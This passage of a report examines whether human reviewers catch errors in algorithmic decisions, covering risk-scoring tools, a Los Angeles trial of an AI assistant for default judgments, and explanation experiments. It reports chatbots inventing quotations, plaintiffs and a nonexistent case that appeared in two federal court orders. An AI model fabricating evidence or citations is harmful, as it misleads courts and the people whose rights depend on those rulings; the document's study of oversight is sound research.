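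Spain has since rebuilt the system. VioGén 2 came into use in October 2024 and a new police protocol on 1 July 2025, according to the Ministry of Territorial Policy's *The new protocol adapts the operating procedure* (2025). In remarks published by the ministry (2025), the head of the unit responsible said that new indicators and better calibration reduce the risk of error. StopVAW's *Spain* (2025) reports that the program no longer classifies anyone as "no risk" and asks the police for more detail. These changes may well improve the ratings, but they don't show whether officers examine the ratings. The 95% figure predates the new version, so it is not evidence of what officers do now.

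Catalonia's prisons use a program called RisCanvi to rate the risk that a prisoner will be violent or reoffend, and the ratings inform decisions on leave and parole. Journalists reported in 2021 that staff departed from the program's rating in 3.2% of cases. No published study is known to be the source of that figure, so it deserves less weight than the Polish one. Catalan prisons were still using the program in 2024.

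### When disagreeing takes more work

The UK Home Office's IPIC tool (Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases) recommends immigration cases for officials to act on. The campaign group Privacy International obtained training material for it. Officials can reportedly accept a recommendation with a click and no explanation, but if they disagree they must tick reasons and write an explanation. The Home Office describes IPIC as a rules-based tool for organising work, and maintains that a caseworker considers every recommendation on its merits.

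It is sensible to ask officials for reasons before they reverse a recommendation, because this deters careless changes and leaves a record that a supervisor can check. But it also makes rejecting a recommendation slower than accepting it. If accepting took five seconds and rejecting took three minutes, an official with a full queue would have a reason to accept a recommendation even when 60% sure it was wrong. The Home Office could remove the difference by asking for a line of explanation either way, at least in a random sample of cases. Some officials would paste in a stock phrase, but they would no longer save time by agreeing.

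IPIC is a small part of a large market. Mackenzie-Gray Scott (2026), in *AI and the Public Sector*, counts more than 1,500 British public contracts for AI, with a reported value of £3.35 billion. He argues that the state and its suppliers, rather than members of the public, should have to find and challenge harmful systems. This matters for IPIC because a migrant who doesn't know that software selected their case can't object to the selection.

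A limit on overrides can discourage disagreement even when the form does not. In *Budgeting Discretion*, Pokharel, Das and Fowler (2026) model a caseworker who can make only a few overrides because places or managers' attention are scarce. The caseworker does best by overriding only when the gain is more than the value of saving the override for later. Suppose two cases remain and the caseworker has one override left. If overriding gains nothing in half of all cases and an average of 10 points in the other half, the override is worth an expected 5 points on the last case. The caseworker should use it now only to gain more than 5 points, and so should leave a 3-point mistake uncorrected even after noticing it.

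Pokharel and colleagues prove, for a broad class of distributions, that if every gain doubles, the threshold doubles too and the caseworker overrides exactly as often as before. The override rate would then be the same whether the decisions concerned small sums or people's safety.

The researchers compared the model with records from homelessness services in St. Louis, where caseworkers assigned households to emergency shelter or to scarcer transitional housing. There was no live algorithm to overrule, so they reconstructed a standard rule from past assignments and counted departures from it. Caseworkers departed from the rule in favour of a type of housing more often when places in it had recently become free. Departures also peaked on Mondays and early in the financial year, although staffing and intake schedules could explain that timing. A fall in the override rate later in the week would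 therefore not show that the recommendations had improved.

### What an override rate can establish

Reviewers change some recommendations that are wrong and some that are right. With e and d as in the formula for escaped errors, and f as the share of correct recommendations that reviewers mistakenly change:

**override rate = e × d + (1 − e) × f**

An outsider usually knows only the left-hand side. The four offices below each handle 10,000 yes-or-no decisions, and reviewers in each office change exactly 100.

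| System and reviewers | Errors before review | Errors caught | Correct decisions spoiled | Wrong decisions after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong in 1% of cases; reviewers catch every error | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong in 2%; reviewers catch half | 200 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Wrong in 10%; reviewers catch a tenth | 1,000 | 100 | 0 | 900 |
| Wrong in 2%; reviewers change 1% at random | 200 | 2 | 98 | 296 |

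All four offices would report an override rate of 1%. The first office's reviewers are perfect, but the last office's reviewers catch only 1% of the errors and raise the number of wrong decisions from 200 to 296.

A low override rate is informative when the system's error rate is known. Each error that reviewers correct requires an override, so the detection rate can be no higher than the override rate divided by the error rate. If the Polish tool had put even 5% of people in the wrong profile, counsellors' recorded changes could have corrected at most 11.6% of those mistakes. A high override rate doesn't show that reviewers are catching errors, since every change could be a mistake. To measure detection, an office needs cases that it already knows to be wrong, which planted errors provide.

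### American judges and the risk scores they overrule

Before a trial in the United States, a judge decides whether to release the defendant and on what conditions. Many courts give the judge a score that estimates the chance that the defendant will miss a hearing or be arrested again. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), one of the best-known tools, bases its score on nine factors. In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) review research on these tools and how judges use them.

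The scores are useful but weak. A common measure of accuracy is how often a tool gives a higher score to a defendant who went on to reoffend or miss court than to one who did not. Guessing would achieve 50%. In a systematic review of six pretrial tools, including the PSA, the results ranged from 64% to 73%. Judges therefore have plenty of room to improve on the scores. They can see things the scores omit, such as remorse or a gang tattoo, but fatigue and a defendant's manner can also sway them.

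The best evidence on the PSA comes from a randomized trial with 1,891 cases. When judges received the PSA's recommendations, they followed them about 70% of the time. Their rates of wrongly strict and wrongly lenient decisions did not differ significantly from those in the comparison group, where judges decided without the PSA. Judges would have agreed with the PSA in many easy cases without seeing it, so the 70% is not a measure of deference, and the null result suggests that seeing it changed little. A related analysis found that the PSA's recommendations were worse than the decisions judges made alone, mainly because it recommended cash bail too readily, so judges may have been reasonable to overrule it about 30% of the time.

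Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2025) asked whether judges who overrule an algorithm improve on it. This is hard to answer because nobody can observe what jailed defendants would have done if released. The researchers used the court's random assignment of cases, which gives each judge a similar mix of defendants. A lenient judge therefore releases some people whom a stricter colleague would have jailed, and how those people later behave provides evidence about the missing outcomes.

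About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it, and most of their overrides were no better than random. These judges resemble the fourth office in the table. The other 10% beat the algorithm, but they were only about six of the 62 judges in the study, so any explanation of their success has to be tentative.

To find out how the successful judges differed from the others, the researchers searched the case reports for facts the algorithm had not used, including aggravating circumstances, homelessness, out-of-state addresses and a pretrial officer's recommendation. Adding these facts improved predictions of the successful judges' decisions, which suggests that those judges used the facts consistently, but it made predictions for the other judges worse. The successful judges were less likely to release defendants with aggravating circumstances or a charge of violence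 against an adult. The unsuccessful ones were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, although such an address is a weak predictor of misconduct.

An earlier study by Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) points to a similar weakness in judges' unaided decisions. Judges released defendants with a predicted risk of 75% nearly as often as those with a risk of 48%. They gave too much weight to the current charge, so they tended to release high-risk people accused of minor crimes and treat low-risk people accused of serious ones as dangerous. In simulations, following the researchers' algorithm could have reduced crime by up to 24.7% or jailing by up to 41.9%. That algorithm was more sophisticated than the tools most courts use, so a court using the PSA should not expect the same reductions.

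Disagreement is harder to assess at sentencing, where a judge may legitimately consider more than risk. Stevenson and Doleac (2024) studied a tool that Virginia introduced in 2003 to steer low-risk offenders away from prison. A defendant's age, marital status, employment and race all helped to predict when judges departed from its advice. The first three were associated with more lenient sentences, while Black defendants received longer ones. A judge who is lenient with a young defendant may believe that youth reduces blame, which the tool does not measure. That reasoning cannot justify the racial pattern, which Dyevre and Shahvaroughi think may reflect bias against people outside the judge's own group. The tool's influence on judges also shrank over the years, the opposite of what automation complacency would lead one to expect.

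Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that these studies do not suggest over-reliance and should calm lawyers' fears of automation bias. That seems right for the American courts studied, but it would be rash to extend the conclusion to all judges, let alone all officials. The European Union's guide describes a tool, used by police and courts in the Basque Country, that rates the risk of severe partner violence. Judges there often lacked the training to interpret the ratings, and in some cases people reportedly followed them without critical evaluation.

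The American judges also had less to fear from disagreeing than the Polish counsellors. A judge has secure authority and sees the score as one document among several, whereas the counsellors' ministry logged every change they made. This difference probably explains much of the gap in override rates, although no study has compared the two groups directly. It doesn't explain why most of the judges did so badly when they disagreed with the scores.

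### Discriminatory advice in hiring and lending

Oversight rules often assume that a person will notice when a system treats a group unfairly. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested this assumption with 1,400 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany, who made hiring or lending choices with AI advice. Some used a system programmed to be fair, and others used an ordinary system that discriminated.

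The professionals were just as likely to follow the discriminatory system as the fair one, and their oversight did not prevent discrimination. Their choices showed less gender bias with the fair system, but their own prejudices still affected the result. In interviews afterwards, participants said they put their company's interests ahead of fairness. The interviews also showed a need for guidance on when to overrule the system.

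This was an experiment, and a bank employee might take more care over a real applicant. The test is still useful because the researchers knew which advice was discriminatory. If reviewers reject good and bad advice equally often, their override rate does not indicate the quality of the system. The choice of system also appears to have reduced discrimination more than having a human reviewer did.

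### Should agencies have to prove that oversight works?

Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, surveyed 41 policy documents from around the world. Twenty of them restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, as the European Union's data protection law does. Others require more, such as Washington State's rule that some uses of facial recognition receive "meaningful human review". Green finds that most of the evidence suggests people cannot reliably provide the oversight that lawmakers are relying on.

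He thinks such policies can do harm as well as fail. A legislature that would have rejected an unreliable algorithm may accept it once someone promises that an official will check every result. When the algorithm then makes a mistake, the agency and the vendor can blame the official who approved it. This could have happened in the Polish scheme, where the counsellor officially made the final decision but had little real control over it, with five minutes for an interview and a manager who might forbid changes.

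Green proposes that a government agency should first justify in writing why it should use an algorithm at all, with evidence that the algorithm improves people's decisions and that the planned human oversight works. The agency would have to publish this justification, and the public would have a chance to review and approve it before the system went into service. If the evidence was insufficient, the agency could not use the algorithm. Poland's ministry, by contrast, kept its scoring rules secret until a court ordered their release in 2016.

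A defender of human oversight can answer that Green blames people for failures caused by their working conditions. The European Union's guide adopts four conditions for effective oversight: the reviewer needs a way to intervene, access to the relevant information, the freedom to overrule the system, and intentions that suit the role. Polish counsellors had a way to intervene but little freedom to use it. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment could reject the advice, but many had their employer's interests in mind. On this view, governments should fix these conditions before concluding that oversight cannot work, since the few judges who beat the algorithm show that some people are able to.

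This is a good reply, and it identifies faults that an agency could fix within months. But the American judges had more authority, time and information than most caseworkers have, and nine in ten still made the results worse when they overruled the algorithm. Good conditions may be necessary, but an agency cannot assume that they are enough. An agency that believes its reviewers will do better can test them, as Green asks.

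His rule has a drawback that he may underrate. While an agency gathers its evidence, people keep making decisions without the algorithm, and nobody asks them to prove that they decide well. If Kleinberg's simulations are even roughly right, some defendants would be jailed unnecessarily during the delay. A fairer rule would compare the assisted process with the existing one and hold both to the same standard. The PSA would be unlikely to pass even that test, since its trial found no improvement in judges' decisions.

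Such a comparison does not need many cases. The PSA trial used 1,891. Soon after profiling began, one understaffed Polish job centre was interviewing 60 to 70 people a day. At that pace it would have interviewed as many people as the trial included in about six weeks, though the ministry would then have had to wait to see who found work.

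## Los Angeles court staff and judges given AI-written reasons

A claim about a debt is easier to check than a risk score. If a company claims that a borrower last paid in December 2022, someone can check that date against the account records in the file. But often nobody does so on the borrower's behalf. When a borrower doesn't answer a lawsuit, the court can issue a default judgment, which grants the creditor's request based on the creditor's own papers and can lead to deductions from the borrower's wages. In the Superior Court of Los Angeles County, the largest trial court in the United States, borrowers answer only 6% of debt collection lawsuits.

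### Four minutes for 55 pages

Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, examined how the court reviews these requests and tested an AI assistant that might help. The team, mostly from Stanford, worked with the court's judges and its research attorneys, the staff lawyers who check requests before a judge rules. These attorneys receive as many as 30,000 requests a year. A file averages about 55 pages, and the attorneys must verify more than a dozen legal requirements. The researchers estimated from the weekly number of requests and the available attorney hours that each case gets four minutes, or about 4.4 seconds per page.

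The requirements in the study apply to debt buyers, companies that buy unpaid debts from lenders and sue to collect them. A debt may be sold several times before the lawsuit, so the company must document every owner since the original lender wrote it off. It must also prove the balance at the write-off and show that the borrower's last payment came less than four years before the lawsuit.

To find out how often defective cases got through, the researchers audited 188 debt-buyer cases from 2023 and 2024 in which the court had granted a default judgment. Three trained law students checked each case independently, and the researchers treated the majority view on each requirement as correct. In 4% of the cases, the court should have refused judgment altogether, for example because the debt was too old. In 10% it should have awarded less money, and in 32% it should have made the company correct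 its papers first.

If the 4% figure held for all 30,000 requests, the court would issue 1,200 judgments a year that it should have refused. The audit found only seven or eight such cases, so the true rate could plausibly be between 2% and 8%. The audit also did not cover lawsuits by original lenders. The 32% figure is less alarming than it looks, because a company that corrected its papers would probably have won anyway.

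The audit covered only granted cases, so it can't show how many bad requests the court stopped. To measure that, the researchers used a random sample of 92 requests. The court refused none of them on the grounds the researchers studied, although six had defects serious enough for refusal. The company's request plays the role of a machine's recommendation here, so the detection rate was zero. Six cases are very few, and attorneys who normally caught 39% of such defects would still miss all six about one time in 20. But even at that rate they would miss most defects, and overreliance on an AI system could not be the cause, because the attorneys weren't using one.

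At four minutes each, 30,000 requests take 2,000 hours a year, about one attorney's full-time work. The students who audited the files averaged 14.1 minutes per case, which would require 7,050 hours. By Naito's measure, the court has 28% of the reviewer time it needs for a check of that depth. It could close the gap by hiring about two and a half more attorneys, a small number for a court of this size, although debt collection is only one of its queues. Collection cases have also increased since 2022, and Worledge and colleagues warn that debt buyers may file even more as they adopt AI.

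### Finding the quotation before writing the reason

The researchers' tool, the Default Assistant, breaks each legal requirement into narrower questions, such as whether the company has stated the date of the last payment. It then handles each question in five steps:

1. Software converts the scanned file into text and retrieves the four or ten pages most relevant to the question.
2. A language model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, picks out the sentences and tables that it needs from those pages.
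3. A text search looks for each extract in the original file. If the search finds the passage, the software substitutes the file's exact wording. If not, it discards the extract.
4. The model receives the surviving extracts and writes a recommendation ("satisfied" or "not satisfied") with an explanation that cites them.
5. The reviewer reads the recommendation beside the quotations, and can open the page of the file where each one appears.

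In one example, the assistant reports that the last payment was on 4 December 2022 and quotes the sentence on page 2 of the company's complaint that gives this date. A reviewer can confirm this in seconds, so it is a verifiable reason, meaning one that points to evidence a reader can check faster than redoing the whole task.

The search in step 3 is the main protection against invented evidence. Language models sometimes make up quotations, and telling a model to cite its sources doesn't prevent this, because it can make up the sources too. The Default Assistant instead requires a separate search to find the model's quotations in the file.

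The search doesn't show whether a quotation is relevant or whether anything else in the file contradicts it. If the software failed to retrieve a page recording a later sale of the debt, the recommendation could be wrong even if every quotation was genuine. Similarly, the figures in the housing office's letter were correct, but it left out the tax refund. The researchers report that such retrieval failures were rare in the 20 cases they used to develop the tool.

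### What the trial measured

The researchers recruited 66 law students and randomly assigned them to review cases with or without the assistant. The students first had 80 minutes of training, which one of the court's research attorneys helped design. Each then reviewed 12 cases, with a limit of ten minutes per case. Both groups used the same on-screen checklist of requirements. The analysis compares 204 reviews from each group, or 408 in total. If all 66 students had reviewed 12 cases, there would have been 792 reviews, and the description of the trial does not explain the difference.

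Students with the assistant judged 94% of requirements correctly, compared with 88% for those without it, a gain of 5.3 percentage points. They also spent 25.9% less time on each requirement, or about 37 seconds instead of 49. The improvement was greatest where reviewers had to search many pages for a fact. Errors fell by 62% on the balance at write-off, 48% on the borrower's address and 47% on the date of the last payment. The assistant saved little time when students checked for a copy of the credit agreement, which is usually in a predictable place.

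For borrowers, the most important result is how many defects the reviewers caught. The table converts the published rates into counts.

| Requirement | Defects | Caught without the assistant | Caught with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last payment proved and recent enough | 32 | 29 | 31 |
| Borrower's address | 19 | 13 | 12 |
| Request asks for no more than the original complaint | 18 | 11 | 17 |
| Balance at write-off | 14 | 11 | 12 |
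| Record of who has owned the debt | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **89** | **67** | **75** |

The detection rate rose from 75% to 84%, but six of the eight additional defects caught involved a single requirement. Some students reviewed the same files as others, and Worledge and colleagues caution that the changes on several requirements, including that one, reflect only one or two cases. The increase is weak evidence that the assistant helps people find defects. Neither group caught more than half of the gaps in ownership records, which reviewers can find only by reasoning through a series of sales.

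The evidence that the assistant reduced unfounded objections is much stronger. Students working alone rejected about 145 requirements that the company had met, while students with the assistant rejected about 77. This drop accounts for 68 of the 76 errors that the assistant removed. Fewer mistaken rejections save time for the court and for creditors with valid claims, but they don't help a borrower sued over a debt that is too old.

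The students also showed some over-reliance, which means accepting a wrong recommendation on a point they would have judged correctly alone. On most requirements, students with the assistant accepted a few wrong recommendations on points that students without it had judged correctly. The researchers found that these losses were smaller than the gains from correct recommendations, and that students caught most of the assistant's mistakes.

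The students caught most of the assistant's mistakes but were not much more accurate than it was. The assistant alone would have made about 106 errors in the 1,428 judgements, and the students who used it made 91. If they corrected more than half of its 106 errors, they must also have overruled at least 39 correct recommendations to end up with 91. Their overrides therefore did slightly more good than harm, a better result than most of the American judges achieved with risk scores, but the net gain of 15 was not statistically significant.

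In a separate test, the researchers changed the borrowers' names in 155 files to suggest different races and genders. The assistant's average accuracy differed between groups by less than one percentage point. The researchers have not yet tested other possible sources of bias, such as addresses and spending patterns.

### Would it work in the court?

The students without the assistant did far better than the court had. They rejected eight of 11 filings with defects serious enough for refusal, while the court had rejected none of its six. Adding the assistant raised the students' total to nine. Most of the improvement over the court's record therefore came without AI, from a checklist, more time and perhaps the knowledge that researchers were watching. The checklist would cost the court very little to adopt, and the researchers acknowledge that it may have improved accuracy.

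The strongest argument for the assistant is speed. The table adds up the time students spent on the seven requirements in the study and compares it with the court's current pace.

| Reviewers | Minutes per case | Hours for 30,000 cases |
|---|---|---|
| Court attorneys now | 4.0 | 2,000 |
| Students with the assistant | 4.3 | about 2,140 |
| Students without it | 5.8 | about 2,880 |
| Students who audited the files | 14.1 | 7,050 |

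If attorneys performed like the students who used the assistant, the court could match those students' accuracy with about 7% more staff time. Attorneys with months of practice might do better, but they might also be so used to granting these requests that they would ignore the assistant's warnings. An overloaded court could also use the assistant to get through cases faster instead of reviewing them more carefully, which would help borrowers little.

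Two features of the trial may have made the assistant look better than it is. The researchers built it around the same breakdown of the law that they used to define the correct answers, so reviewers who followed its logic were likely to reach those answers. The trial also lasted only four hours, including training, which gave reviewers little time to develop automation complacency. On the other hand, an updated assistant would probably perform better, because GPT-4.1 dates from 2025 and newer models have long since surpassed it.

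Worledge and colleagues are planning a year-long study in the court, which should show whether attorneys become less careful as they use the software. They also raise a problem that accuracy trials would not reveal. Several of the court's judges are considering a stricter reading of the rules on hearsay evidence. Once the current reading is built into software, changing it also means changing the program, which could make judges slower to reconsider it.

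### Two federal orders that skipped review

In July 2025 two federal judges withdrew decisions after lawyers pointed out quotations and other details that did not exist. In both cases, junior staff had used a commercial chatbot.

| | Securities case, New Jersey | Education case, Mississippi |
|---|---|---|
| Judge | Julien Neals | Henry Wingate |
| Date of the decision | 30 June 2025 | 20 July 2025 |
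| Who used AI | A law school intern, for research with ChatGPT | A law clerk, for drafting with Perplexity |
| Usual checks before release | Skipped | Skipped |
| Who reported the errors | Defence lawyers, after 22 days | The state's lawyers, after two days |

The New Jersey case concerned CorMedix, a company whose investors accused it of misleading them. Senator Grassley (2025), then chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee, set out the opinion's errors in a letter asking the judge for an explanation. The opinion attributed two statements to the defendants that did not appear in the sources it cited, and it included quotations from earlier court decisions that did not contain them. It also stated that courts had refused to dismiss cases that they had dismissed.

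In reply, Neals (2025) wrote that the intern had broken both the judge's ban on generative AI and the law school's. Drafts in his chambers normally go through several reviews, including a citation check, but someone had published an early draft by mistake. Wingate (2025) gave almost the same explanation for the Mississippi order, which temporarily blocked a state law against diversity programmes in public education. He attributed the errors to "a lapse in human oversight". Neither judge said whether he had read the draft before its release.

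The Mississippi order had more errors. According to Arrington (2026), in *Federal appeals court takes state DEI case away from Judge Henry Wingate*, it named 11 plaintiffs who had never been part of the case, including a library association and a student union. It also attributed four phrases to the state law that are not in it, and relied on sworn statements from four people who appear nowhere in the record. Wingate's chambers replaced the order within three days, but the corrected version still cited *Cousins v. School Board of City of Norfolk*, a supposed 1974 appeals court decision that does not exist. An article carried by News From The States reported that the local news outlet Mississippi Today had tried to look up the case.

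Robinson (2026), in *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge’s orders cite fabricated parties*, reports that on 22 October 2026, more than a year after that citation, a federal appeals court cancelled Wingate's later injunction against the law and gave the case to another judge. Its reasons included the invented material and what it considered misreadings of Supreme Court precedent. The court did not decide whether the law is constitutional. It imposed no penalty on Wingate, though lawyers who file invented citations can face fines and referral to disciplinary bodies.

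If the judges' accounts are accurate, no reviewer looked for invented material in the original decisions, so those decisions don't show that human reviewers fail to spot it. The corrected Mississippi order is more troubling because it still contained the nonexistent case, even though the chambers knew that the first version had serious errors and had good reason to check the rest.

Lawyers for the other side found the errors because they read the decisions closely and knew what their clients had said. Most borrowers in Los Angeles have no lawyer to do this. An invented payment date in a default judgment could go unnoticed until the borrower's employer began deducting money from their wages, and even then the borrower might not know how to challenge it.

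### What tracing a reason to its source can catch

A search like the Default Assistant's would have caught many of the errors in the two federal decisions. It would have found no match in the state law for the four phrases, or in the cited sources for the defendants' supposed statements. A search of a legal database would have found no *Cousins* decision. Wingate has since adopted a manual version of this check. A second clerk must independently review every draft, and staff must print each cited case from a legal database and attach it to the final draft, which would expose any case that doesn't exist.

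A search would have missed other errors. It can confirm that an earlier court wrote a sentence, but not that the judge has correctly reported who won. It also can't show whether a judge has misread a precedent, as the appeals court believed Wingate had. Someone who understands the law still has to read the source, although a link to the right page makes this quicker.

The Los Angeles audit showed that court staff were already missing serious defects without AI, so the federal cases don't show that courts would be safe if they kept AI out. AI-supplied reasons seem to help reviewers when each one cites a page in the file that they can check quickly. If the citations don't lead to real sources, the AI adds to reviewers' work, because they have to look up every citation to find out.

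### Court policies and judges' habits

The federal courts issued interim guidance on AI on 31 July 2025, just after the two withdrawals. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts (2025) told Grassley that the guidance cautions judges against delegating decisions to AI and recommends that users independently verify everything AI produces. It also asks users to consider whether to disclose their use of AI, and encourages each court to define the tasks for which its staff may use approved tools.

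Verifying everything is sound advice, but it takes time, and busy chambers have a reason to skip some checks. An outright ban can also fail. Neals's intern ignored his, which he had announced only by word of mouth and has now put in writing. A total ban would also be hard to define because, as both judges noted, the commercial software their staff use to check citations has AI built in. The staff must therefore verify the software's work too.

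Jaitley, Linna and colleagues (2026) surveyed a random sample of federal judges in late 2025 for *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts*. Of the 502 judges they approached, 112 replied, and more than 60% of those had used AI in their judicial work (LawNext, *Survey Finds Majority of Federal Judges Have Used AI in Their Work*, 2026). Only 22.4% used it daily or weekly (Northwestern University, *Federal Judges Report Broad Adoption of AI Tools*, 2026). About a third of the judges permit or encourage AI in their chambers, while nearly 18% discourage it and 20% formally prohibit it (Law360, *Majority Of Federal Judges Using AI For Work, Study Says*).

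The survey's response rate was 22.3%, so these percentages may not represent federal judges as a whole. Judges who are curious about AI may have been more willing to answer, and those who had made mistakes with it less so. The figures also measure how often judges use AI, which reveals little about how carefully they check it. A report by the National Center for State Courts also has a limited sample, because it is based on interviews with early adopters only. According to Law360's *Judges Using AI For Some Tasks, But Cautious About Risks*, these early adopters found AI most useful for administrative work such as planning training events and drafting speeches, though some also used it to summarize long filings or draft written work.

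The Los Angeles court is also testing AI on harder tasks than checking debt claims. KFI AM 640's *L.A. County Courts Test AI Tool to Help Judges Write Rulings* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the court gave about six civil judges a tool from Learned Hand, a company, that summarizes legal motions and drafts tentative rulings. The parties can usually read a tentative ruling and argue against it before the judge makes it final, which gives lawyers a chance to find mistakes that borrowers in default cases rarely get. According to LAist, a second large California court is also testing the tool, and documents suggest that its use could extend to criminal cases.

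Learned Hand promises that everything the tool produces will link to its source in the case file and go through several rounds of verification. Links are a sensible feature. In an earlier experiment with 206 law students, which Worledge and colleagues cite, AI highlighting of legal complaints cut the time needed by 30% with no measured loss of quality, whereas AI summaries alone improved neither speed nor quality. But a ruling on a contested motion depends on which arguments the judge finds persuasive, which links can't settle. A draft could cite the file accurately throughout and still give too little space to the losing side's best point. Nobody appears to have published a test of how often judges notice such problems in Learned Hand's drafts.

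### India's draft rules

India has a far larger backlog than Los Angeles, with more than 56 million cases according to the blogger rawveg's *Fifty-Seven Million Cases* (2026). On 3 June 2026, the Supreme Court of India invited comments on its draft *Regulations for Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Courts, 2026*. The draft would allow courts to use AI for research, drafting, translation and transcription. Lawyers could also use AI to prepare their documents if they told the court, according to Bar and Bench's *Lawyers can use AI if...Supreme Court releases draft regulations*.

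India's draft prohibits AI from deciding cases or passing sentence. It also bans all risk scores, including those that predict reoffending or assess a witness's credibility, and no authority could relax these bans. This is much stricter than American practice. It is also an odd match for the evidence, because Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found that risk scores have had at most modest effects on judges' decisions, while the AI drafting that India would allow has been studied much less.

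AI drafting has already caused trouble in India, where a trial court relied on precedents that AI had invented, according to Chambers and Partners' *Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Courts*. The proposed rules require AI to remain "strictly subservient to human judgment", and a judge who signed AI-written orders without reading them would violate them. But judges would be under great pressure to sign quickly, since spending ten minutes on each of 56 million cases would take more than nine million hours.

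The court later gave the public until 15 July 2026 to comment, according to the High Court of Uttarakhand's *Extension of time for submission of views/comments by stakeholders* (2026). The court does not appear to have issued a final version of the rules.

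## Whether a machine's explanation helps people catch its mistakes

The Los Angeles assistant gave law students a recommendation, an explanation and quotations from the file together, so the trial cannot show which of these helped. Other researchers have tested them separately. In most of these experiments, explanations did not help people catch errors, and in several they made people more willing to accept wrong advice. Many had expected explanations to act as a safeguard, because a reader who sees bad reasoning should reject the conclusion.

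### How the experiments work

In the usual experiment, participants judge similar cases for which the researchers know the right answers. Some decide alone, some see an AI system's advice, and some see the advice with an explanation. The researchers make sure that some of the advice is wrong, either by choosing cases that a real system gets wrong or by writing the advice themselves. They isolate the effect of the explanation by comparing the two groups that see advice. To measure over-reliance, they use the group that decides alone to see which errors the others would have avoided without advice.

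Suppose the housing office tries this with 100 rent claims, 20 of which its system gets wrong. These numbers are invented.

| How staff decide | Right on the 80 claims with correct advice | Right on the 20 claims with wrong advice | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 56 | 14 | 70 |
| With advice | 72 | 10 | 82 |
| With advice and an explanation | 76 | 8 | 84 |

The explanations lower the detection rate from 50% to 40%, although a manager who looked only at the last column would adopt them. Staff working alone would have decided 14 of those 20 claims correctly.

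If staff kept behaving as they do in the table, explanations would raise overall accuracy as long as the system erred on fewer than a third of claims. Above that rate, explanations would lower accuracy, which is when the office most needs reviewers to catch mistakes. For example, if the rules changed, nobody updated the software, and it started getting half the claims wrong, staff who see explanations would decide about 68 claims in 100 correctly, compared with 70 if they worked alone.

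Averages are also misleading when the AI is much more accurate than the people, because anything that makes people follow it will raise their scores. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, found this problem in several earlier studies. In one, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 51% of the time alone and 75% of the time with an AI that explained its answers. The AI alone was right 87% of the time, so people would have done better by ignoring the explanations and copying every answer.

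### Explanations that persuade

Bansal and colleagues therefore chose cases where the AI was about as accurate as people. They asked 1,626 participants to judge whether beer or book reviews were positive, or to answer logic questions from the American law school admission test. For the reviews, the AI's explanation highlighted the words that most influenced its verdict. For the logic questions, one of the researchers condensed explanations of the right answers from a test-preparation book and wrote arguments in the same style for the wrong ones.

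People who saw the AI's recommendation and its stated confidence were more accurate than either the AI or people working alone. On beer reviews they were right 89% of the time, compared with 84% for the AI and 82% for people alone. Adding explanations did not measurably improve their accuracy. Explanations often raised accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong, so the two effects roughly cancelled out. Explanations by a human expert did no better on the reviews than the AI's own. One likely reason explanations didn't help is that people could already use the confidence score to decide which recommendations to check. The AI got eight of the 50 reviews in each set wrong, and seven of those errors were in the half it was less confident about.

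The book reviews were a partial exception. When the AI was wrong about a review, people who saw explanations of its choice were about 5% more accurate than people who saw only its confidence score. Most people could spot these errors unaided, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that people learned to rely on the AI less after seeing obvious mistakes. Participants also found out after every answer whether they had been right, whereas an official who approves refusal letters seldom does.

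Buçinca and colleagues (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested ways to make people think before accepting an AI's advice. They showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with something similar in flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient for three-quarters of the meals. Some people saw the AI's advice and explanation immediately. Others used one of three "cognitive forcing" designs: they made their own choice before seeing the advice and could then revise it, waited 30 seconds for the advice, or had to click a button to see it. The table shows the share of choices that identified the right ingredient to replace.

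| Design | All meals | Meals with wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42% | 49% |
| Explained advice at once | 56% | 8% |
| Explained advice with cognitive forcing | 57% | 27% |

The pattern from the housing example appears here in real data, and it is much more extreme. Average accuracy rose by 14 points, while success on the meals with wrong advice collapsed. This resembles the "cognitive surrender" Boughey mentions in connection with students, since people who could often find the right answer stopped finding it once a machine offered a wrong one. The experiment had no group that saw advice without an explanation, so the explanations may not have caused the collapse.

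Cognitive forcing more than tripled success on the misleading meals, but people still did far worse on them than they would have with no AI. Judging from the figures, people who went through it were also right less often when the advice was correct, on about 67% of those meals compared with 72% for people who saw the advice at once. The drawbacks would be greater in an overloaded office like the housing office, where reviewers have 22 seconds per case if they look at everything. A 30-second wait on each case would take more than their whole day.

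Buçinca and colleagues also found that people who trusted and liked a system more tended to do worse when it was wrong. An agency that chooses its software by staff preference may therefore pick the version that makes staff least careful.

### When checking costs less than doing

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that people choose whether to defer to a machine by weighing the effort of checking its answer against the risk of being wrong. To check an explanation of a reading-comprehension answer, for example, a person has to read the passage, which is most of the work of answering the question. Many people will skip the check and accept the answer. On this account, an explanation reduces over-reliance only if it makes checking much easier than doing the task.

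The researchers tested this with mazes. Participants had to work out which of four exits a maze led to, with advice from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. Some of them also saw the AI's route highlighted, and whenever the AI was wrong, this route passed through a wall. The highlighted route made no difference to over-reliance in mazes of 10 by 10 and 25 by 25 squares. It reduced over-reliance in 50 by 50 mazes, because following a line is far quicker than searching such a large maze. The researchers had expected an effect in the 25 by 25 mazes too, so the saving in effort apparently has to be large for an explanation to reduce over-reliance.

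In further experiments, over-reliance fell more when the explanation was easier to check. It also fell when a correct answer earned more money, which supports the view that people choose how carefully to check.

The mazes made the explanations look good in one respect, because every wrong answer came with a visible flaw, such as a line through a wall. The housing office's mistaken refusal letter had no flaw that was as easy to see.

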